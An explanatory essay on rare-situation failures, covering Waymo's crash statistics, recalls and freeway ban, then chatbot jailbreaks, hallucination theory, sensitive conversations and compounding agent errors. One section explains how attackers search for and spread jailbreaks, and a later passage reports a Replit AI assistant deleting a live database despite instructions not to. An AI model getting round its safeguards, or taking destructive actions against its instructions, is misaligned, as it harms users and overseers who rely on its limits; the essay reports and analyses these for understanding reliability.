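Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The biggest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88, and human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up about half of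 Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those involving human drivers.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, checked the company's record with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They started from the crash reports that driverless car companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. These reports are hard to compare with data on human crashes. Until June 2025, companies had to report even a scraped underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police.

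The researchers reduced 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 to 736 separate crashes on public roads. From each description, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known operator. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The judgements are subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a "yes" raised Waymo's rate.

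The two analyses disagree about how often people crash. The table shows crashes with injuries per million miles.

| Area | Waymo cars, company analysis | Human drivers, company analysis | Waymo cars, IIHS | Human drivers, IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
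| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is five times the one from IIHS. The company raises its benchmark to allow for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment and used the whole urban area. Waymo's count of its own crashes is also higher, because it includes any alleged injury, however slight. The overall reductions are still almost the same, at 82% and 81%, though this is partly luck, since the figures for individual cities differ more. Even with the company's higher count for its own cars and the lower human rate from IIHS, Waymo has 55% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

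Part of the reduction comes from empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Both comparisons also leave out freeways.

For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter read Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction or ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. The accounts are the company's own. A car can also cause a rear-end crash by braking for no good reason, and the reporter found a couple of crashes where this may have happened.

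When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, they had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV pulled out to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's safety comparison leaves out crashes like this one, in which its car made no contact, because police records of human crashes leave them out too. The comparison also can't account for dangerous mistakes that cause no crash, which include most of the failures described below.

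### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping but then driving on too early. Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update, which Waymo installs itself because it owns the cars.) The software had long included a feature that moves a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

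The cars therefore recognised the bus and had rules for responding to it. They failed because two sensible rules conflicted, and the failure appeared only after an update to another part of the software. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first case on September 22, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases by late November. In one, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. At least five came after Waymo had told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the federal official Tanya Topka (2025) asked whether the company would keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling, as the district wanted.

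Some of those five cars may not have had the new software yet, since installing it took 12 days, but that delay cannot explain the later violations. The district also tried to help train the cars, without success, according to a March 2026 Wired article cited by Koopman, *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars to find out whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times article *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

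One possible reason is that a car can pass a school bus illegally in several ways. The recall notice describes cars that stop and then set off too early. A car that never stops has a different fault and may need a different repair, even though the police would write the same ticket. Waymo's update included other changes to how its cars behave around school buses, but no one can tell from a list of violations how many separate faults caused them.

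### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove in.

In Koopman's example of a flooded road, a system has no basis for choosing a response. Waymo's car at least detected the danger, but it lacked a suitable response. The right response on a fast road is not obvious, because stopping there is also dangerous.

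Waymo first responded the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where they were likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the notice in May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restriction covered only faster roads, which may be why it did not prevent this. Avoiding a dangerous condition also depends on predicting where it will occur, and a street can flood before a company updates its map.

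### A power cut and a fireworks show

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and left many Waymo cars stuck in the streets. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) links the problem to cars waiting at junctions for remote assistants to confirm what to do. A car that requests help at a single dark traffic light loses little time, but in a power cut many cars request help at once.

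On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront to watch fireworks. As they tried to leave, Waymo's cars blocked junctions, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times. Silicon Canals also reports that several cars ran out of battery in the gridlock and needed towing.

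Unlike the power cut, the fireworks were predictable. The date is the same every year, and the city knew roughly where the crowd would be. A street full of people and fireworks is unusual for a car's software, but a company planning where to send its cars that evening could have expected it.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in late 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Most freeway miles are uneventful, with no junctions or pedestrians, so a system can become good at them quickly, but the exceptions happen at high speed.

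Roadworks were the exception that caused the most trouble. The table combines the company's summer notice (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) with an account of its November filing from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures |
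| May 18 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven times | Paused freeway rides, updated the software from June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Entered closed freeway lanes, eight times | Restricted freeway driving again on November 6 |
| November 9 | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed, three times | Added more restrictions on November 10 and 11 |

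Waymo said that in the May entries the software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given more weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. The June update improved recognition, raised the priority of roadworks and made cars slow down if they might be in a closed lane. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one. These changes addressed both causes Waymo had identified, yet by October cars were entering closed lanes again.

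On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The same day, the company stopped driverless freeway rides in every other city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its service on ordinary streets continued.

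Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026) and pointed out that the entries on US 101 had caused no collisions or injuries. It is hard to accept that the episodes were largely isolated when there were 24 entries in seven months, many of them after a fix.

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One was for the closed lanes, and on November 20 the company was still working on a permanent remedy. The other followed a crash in May that closely resembles Koopman's example of the hand-held stop sign. A police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and once the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off and hit another vehicle. Its software had recognized the signal but did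 not keep applying it while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 6.

In the school bus, flood and police officer cases, the car detected what mattered and then did the wrong thing. Counting rare objects in driving data, such as ambulances or strollers, would not have revealed any of these problems. More pictures of school buses would not necessarily have solved them either, because the cars needed to learn which consideration should take priority and for how long.

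### Why a growing fleet has more incidents

Driverless cars can become safer while their failures appear in the news more often, because the number of incidents per week is the failure rate per mile times the number of miles driven per week. Waymo's mileage has grown very fast. Its cars drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles combined in all of 2024. Waymo reported that its fleet's cumulative total was a little over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million at the end of June, an increase of about 51 million miles in three months.

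Suppose Waymo's cars make a particular mistake once every ten million miles, and nobody fixes it. The mistake would happen about four times a year at the fleet's 2024 pace and about 20 times a year at its spring 2026 pace, even though each car is as safe as before. To keep the number of incidents constant, Waymo would have had to cut the failure rate to a fifth of what it was.

Similarly, crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

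A larger fleet also collects more experience, which should reduce the failure rate. To see whether this is enough, suppose that a fleet's failure rate equals the unseen share, which falls as D^(−(1−1/s)) for a Zipf tail. If its weekly mileage and its total experience D both grow by a factor g, the number of incidents per week changes by a factor of

g · g^(−(1−1/s)) = g^(1/s)

This is more than 1 whenever g is. If the fleet and its experience both grow fivefold, the fleet has 2.2 times as many incidents per week with s = 2, and 2.9 times as many with s = 1.5. To keep the number constant, the fleet would need 25 times as much experience in the first case and 125 times as much in the second.

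The calculation assumes that cars learn only from what they meet on the road. Developers can make faster progress by simulating rare situations or searching old recordings for them. Progress can also be slower when a company expands into new cities and onto freeways, because this changes the input distribution and adds types of situations that its earlier driving did not include. Both effects apply to Waymo, whose fleet grew about fivefold, to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas.

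### When many cars fail at once

The formula counts incidents as separate, but a power cut affects hundreds of cars in the same hour, which is worse than the same number of incidents spread out. Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars and ten remote assistants, who each need 90 seconds to deal with a request. Together the assistants can handle 400 requests an hour.

If each car in a fleet of 1,000 requests help once a day, at random times, the fleet makes about 42 requests an hour. Somebody is nearly always free to help, so each car waits about 90 seconds for a solution, or 25 hours in total across the fleet. If all 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, the last one waits two and a half hours and the average wait is an hour and a quarter. The total wait rises to 1,250 hours, 50 times as long, for the same number of requests. The queue never clears if every car has to send another request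 at the next dark traffic light.

The effect on other people can be even worse. Drivers can usually get round one stalled car, but when dozens stall in the same neighbourhood, they block the detours round one another, and an ambulance may have no clear route.

The freeway entries also came in clusters. Of the 24 in the table, five happened on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. If the entries had been independent and averaged one every nine days, seven in one day would have been almost impossible. Unless somebody notices in time, one car after another can drive into the same closure. Developers also learn less from such a cluster than from the same number of separate failures, because seven cars driving through one gap in the cones reveal only that gap.

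### Are these edge cases?

After a driverless car illegally passed a school bus in September 2025, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the incident an "edge case" and said freeways have different ones. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, rejected the term in a July 8, 2026 letter to all developers of driverless cars.

In the letter, NHTSA (2026) reported a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. Some drove into emergency scenes, and others failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and wrote that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The agency told developers to put resources into the problem immediately and present their solutions in meetings before the end of the month.

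The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the details point to Waymo. City leaders in Austin had complained that Waymo's cars got in the way of the response to a mass shooting in March. Silicon Canals treats the July 4 fireworks as the trigger for the letter, but Morrison does not mention the fireworks and describes a pattern going back several months.

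Morrison and Mawakana are partly using the same words for different things. Morrison means that emergencies are common in the world, but gives no figures. They are not especially common for a single driver, but a large fleet would meet them routinely. Suppose a car meets one every 50,000 miles, which is several years of driving for many people. A fleet that covers four million miles a week would then meet 80 a week.

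Mawakana and Morrison could both be right, he about the world and she about the car, because Koopman's definition depends only on the training data. But on that definition, "edge case" describes a gap in the developer's work and does not excuse it. Koopman complains that companies use the term to dismiss embarrassing news stories, as if rare failures were unimportant. Whatever we call encounters with school buses and fire engines, developers can prepare for them before a car has one, since school buses run to a timetable and fire engines have flashing lights so that other drivers will notice them.

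Waymo responds to such complaints that the incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is true, and it is a good reply to the claim that the cars are dangerous on average. But it does not help an ambulance crew behind a stalled car, and a regulator cannot tell from it whether the same failure will happen again.

### What is known about Tesla

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin is much smaller than Waymo's, and official data do not allow a fair comparison of the two. Tesla reported two crashes with injuries in July 2025 and none between August and early 2026, according to Understanding AI. Tesla also blacked out almost all the important details in its crash reports. The federal government does not require companies to publish how many miles their cars drive, and Waymo is the only driverless car company that provides enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate.

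According to Waymo, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars there have 0.52. By the rule of three, a fleet with no injury crashes would need to drive about 920,000 miles to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than the human drivers, and about 5.8 million to show that it was safer than Waymo's cars. Without Tesla's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether its months without injury crashes meet either standard, or whether the two crashes in July 2025 reflect a high rate or bad luck.

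More information is available about Full Self-Driving, the system in Tesla's ordinary cars, but a person has to supervise it, so its record cannot substitute for that of a driverless taxi. Senator Markey's office (2026) also wrote to NHTSA about "serious statistical problems" in the system's safety data. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, one day after it launched in Austin.

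### Why a few failures can stop a good average

California's regulator barred Waymo from freeways when the company's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure is an average from city streets, so it doesn't show how the cars handle freeway roadworks. Closed lanes also make up so little of the cars' driving that the average could stay good even if every closed lane confused them.

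The lack of collisions also doesn't show that the entries were safe. Cars entered closed lanes 11 times in October and early November without hitting anyone. If the entries were independent, the chance of a collision on each one could be as high as 24%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The entries came in clusters, so they are weaker evidence of safety than 11 independent entries would be. With people working on foot in the closed lanes, a single collision could be fatal.

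One bad event can also end a programme. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes, although neither was necessarily typical of how the cars drove.

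A ban on all of Waymo's driving would probably have led to more injuries. The company estimated in early 2026 that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. California's order avoids most of that harm by leaving the city service running. Nobody knows yet whether the order makes freeways safer, because Waymo's published comparison does not cover them.

The order makes the company's growth depend on situations that make up a tiny part of its driving. To return to the freeway, the company must prove to the DMV that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles. Another 100 million good miles on city streets would make the average more certain but would not meet that condition.

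## Chatbots and agents: how the tail differs in language

When closed lanes confused Waymo's cars, the company could keep them off freeways. A company that runs a chatbot has no equivalent restriction, because users can type anything. To keep the chatbot away from a subject, the company has to make it recognise that subject in whatever words people choose. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-word messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and many of the rest call for the same handling, so there are far fewer types of situation than messages. But conversation has no limits comparable to those that roads, traffic laws and physics place on what a car can meet.

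Errors in chat are usually much less harmful than errors on the road. Users can also try again, while a car that misreads a hand-held stop sign does not get a second attempt. Suppose a model writes a short program that works 90% of the time, and the user runs it and asks for another whenever it fails. If the attempts fail independently, 99.9% of users have a working program within three attempts, which is two more nines than the model achieves in one.

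Retrying helps only if somebody can recognise a failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Someone who asked only once would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

### When someone is looking for the failure

Some users search for failures on purpose. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions whenever a request combines a certain kind of role-play with an odd format, and ordinary users produce that combination once in ten billion requests. At a billion requests a day, the failure happens about once every ten days. Then someone tries variations on known tricks, of which one in 500 works, and posts the first success online. If 50,000 people paste it into the chatbot the next day, the failure occurs once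 in 20,000 requests, or 500,000 times as often as before.

The length of the search depended on the share of the searcher's own attempts that worked, not on the natural frequency of one in ten billion. At a success rate of one in 500, a search takes 500 attempts on average, which a script can make in minutes. The searcher does much the same thing as a developer who uses importance sampling, but the searcher's failures really happen, so nobody can weight them back down to their natural frequency afterwards.

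A search can also be short. Angell and colleagues found that just rewording a request could make a harmful answer thousands of times as likely.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests with known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On requests about non-violent crime, ChatGPT's default model of October 2025 avoided unsafe output 95.7% of the time, up from 92.6% in August. If each attempt had an independent 4.3% chance of success, an attacker would have an 89% chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. If a few jailbreaks always work and the rest never do, the attacker only has to find one that works and can then reuse it. Either way, the 95.7% rate is a poor measure of how well the model withstands a persistent attacker.

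### Rare facts

Most users are not attackers, and the best-studied part of their tail is rare facts, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used software to find the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of text. For each quiz question, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly with about ten such documents and more than 55% with about 10,000.

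People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so the questions about rare facts were not simply harder. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally matched many documents, which suggests that the documents had made the model more accurate. It hardly changed on questions that had matched few, because the model had already got most of those wrong. The document counts are rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten matching documents may include only about three useful ones.

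Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 documents, although their introduction gives 10¹⁵ for competitive accuracy on rare questions. Storing 10¹⁸ parameters at two bytes each would take two million terabytes.

That forecast now looks too pessimistic. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring storage and recall separately. The storage test gave the model the passage that leads up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. The recall test asked four questions without the passage, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.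 The gap between popular and rare facts was a few percentage points for storage and often more than 25 points for recall.

Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model passes each test or question independently, with a probability of 95% for popular facts and 85% for rare ones. It would appear to store 99.8% of the popular facts and 97.8% of the rare ones, but to know only 81% and 52%, even though storage and recall are equally difficult in this example. Real tests are not independent, so the definitions probably don't explain the whole contrast. When Calderon and colleagues let the models reason before answering, the models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, which suggests that they had stored much of the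 knowledge they seemed to lack. However, even little-read Wikipedia pages are far from the rarest text, since developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training.

Rarity still lowers accuracy in recent models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from subjects with millions of published works to subjects with fewer than 50. Software then checked every reference against library catalogues and gave it a score between 0 and 1. For 16 models of known size, the average score roughly followed

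score = σ(α · log₁₀P + β · log₁₀S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Size and topic together accounted for 60% of the variance. On average, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22 among Llama models. A tenfold larger model could therefore make up for a topic being several hundred times rarer.

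Smith and colleagues explain this with a signal-to-noise ratio, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do for training, but here the noise comes from other facts stored in the same parameters. Smith and colleagues' scores probably overstate the models' ability, because the models could choose the references in which they had the most confidence. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), also concludes that failures on rare knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

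### Facts seen only once

A model cannot recall a fact that its training text never mentioned. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the Good-Turing estimate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to work out how often a model will then hallucinate, or state a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that are asked questions and can answer "I don't know". Nature published the latest version, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

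Suppose a model trains on statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of the statements are about people who appear only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people who do not appear in the training data. A model that imitates the source well will produce statements about such people equally often. It has no information about their birthdays, so it will get about 364 in 365 wrong. Just under 20% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, even though all the statements it trained on were true.

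The formal result for N training examples is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ (share seen once) − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If 20% of a billion examples are seen once and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 18.9%. With a million examples, that minimum drops to 7.7%, and with 10,000 the formula gives no guarantee. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about the share of examples seen once, so nobody can prove a much higher lower bound from the same assumptions.

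Calibration is meant in a weak sense here. δ is the difference between how often the model and the source give any of the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/m. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is above zero, scaling the probabilities of these answers up or down would reduce the loss.

The proof also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing one person's birthday does not help with another's. It assumes that each fact has only one wording, and that the training examples are true, independent, and from the same distribution as users' later questions. Errors in the training text, or a different mix of questions, would probably make the model worse. The 2024 version, which had no questions, also had to assume that, among statements missing from the training data, false ones far outnumber true ones and all are about equally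 likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound guarantees nothing once the training set is large enough, unless probability is also assumed to be spread evenly over the unseen statements.

The bound does not explain errors about facts that appear repeatedly. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, but they have often invented scholarly references, even though a real publication usually appears in several catalogues and on its authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the network, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. Smith and colleagues found that larger models gave more accurate references, which fits this explanation.

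Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound on very simple models that generate each item based on the one before it. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to only about 50%, because the models became less calibrated and the bound subtracts miscalibration. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups with larger language models. The results move in the direction the theory predicts, but they do not show what share of facts appears only once in a commercial chatbot's training data.

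### Declining to answer

The bound applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text, so it does not make hallucinations inevitable. Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, which removes the error. The model is then poorly calibrated as an imitator of text, because people rarely write "I don't know" in an obituary, for example. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined all other questions. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable.

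*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues instead that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucinations as rare as anyone likes. This is correct in principle but helps little in practice when the tail is heavy, because each further nine of reliability can take a thousand times as much data or more. No amount of data would help a model give a birthday that nobody has published.

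Declining works better, but it also reduces the number of right answers. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 4,326 short factual questions twice, compare its two answers and decline if they disagreed. Judging from their scores, wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most benchmarks count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the more careful version would rank lower even though it makes about a third as many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who use such scores to choose between models end up favouring models that guess.

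### Rare conversations

Declining is a poor response when the rare input comes from a person in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often such inputs occur. The table converts the estimated shares into numbers of people using the figure of more than 800 million weekly users from Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025).

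| Possible sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total. OpenAI warns that all the figures are sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose that 0.05% of users show suicidal intent, and that the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 0.145% of all users, close to the published figure, and more than two-thirds of those flags would be false alarms. The true number could also be higher than the estimate if the detector misses many cases. If it were only a third of the estimated 1.2 million, it would still be 400,000 people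 a week.

The failure rates need equally careful interpretation. OpenAI compared its default model from August 2025 with the version it released on October 3, in test conversations and in real use.

| Subject | Failures on test, August | Failures on test, October | Reduction on test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
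| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

A failure here is any response that does not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines, and software graded the tests. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people would be wrong. For psychosis and emotional reliance, the improvement is much larger on the tests than in real use. One likely reason is that OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and a new model can improve a lot on those cases without improving as much elsewhere.

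A 65% reduction in failures adds less than half a nine. OpenAI did not publish the failure rate in real use, so nobody outside the company can tell how many nines it has reached. If only one in 1,000 of the people showing suicidal intent received a bad response, that would be 1,200 people a week. That is 1.5 per million users, too few to notice in any average over all conversations.

Whether a chatbot has failed is harder to judge than whether a car has entered a closed lane. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a developer who wanted 99.9% of responses to be right would first have to decide whose judgement to use.

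Other chatbot failures concern ordinary requests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice. People presumably consult such a service mainly to learn the rules, so the failure probably had little to do with rare inputs. It also shows that errors do little harm only when the user notices them before acting. Companies may have to pay for errors that users don't catch in time. According to an American Bar Association article cited in the paper, a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed in 2024 that companies are liable for information their chatbots provide.

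### How errors compound over many steps

An agent may open files, run commands and fill in forms for hours before anybody looks at the result. If all n steps of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
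| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If tasks become ten times as long, the agent must cut its error rate per step to about a tenth to complete the same share of them. The agent is also more likely to encounter inputs from the tail during a longer task. If one step in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar type of situation, about 10% of 100-step tasks include at least one.

The formula underestimates the completion rate when errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never fails on 90% of tasks and fails on 10% of the steps in the rest. Its average success rate per step is 99%, from which the formula predicts that it will complete 37% of 100-step tasks, but it actually completes about 90%. When errors cluster this way, the true completion rate is always at least as high as the formula predicts from the average.

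Agents can also correct their mistakes. If an agent with 99% success per step notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. An agent can fix a program that fails a test, but correcting errors afterward would not have helped in a case Rabanser and colleagues cite, where an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

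The formula can also be too optimistic, because one error can cause others. Suppose an agent ruins the task in only 0.1% of steps as long as it has understood everything correctly. In another 1% of steps it makes a small mistake, such as misreading a file name, which does no immediate damage but raises the chance of ruining the task to 5% in every later step. The agent then completes 41% of 100-step tasks. A developer who tested each step from a clean start would measure 99.9% success and expect the agent to complete 90% of them.

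### Separating reliability from capability

An agent's average success rate does not show whether its failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 90%. The first always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has a 90% chance of succeeding on any task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds every time on 90% of tasks, and the second on about 59%. People can learn which tasks not to give the first agent. They have to check everything the second one does, but they can retry the tasks it fails, which would not help with the first.

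Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure such differences. Their paper first appeared in February 2026, and the later conference version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent ran every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where possible. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

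They scored four aspects of reliability:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs go the same way
- robustness to new wording, new formats and broken tools
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm that does

Their overall score averages the first three. They kept safety separate because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1%.

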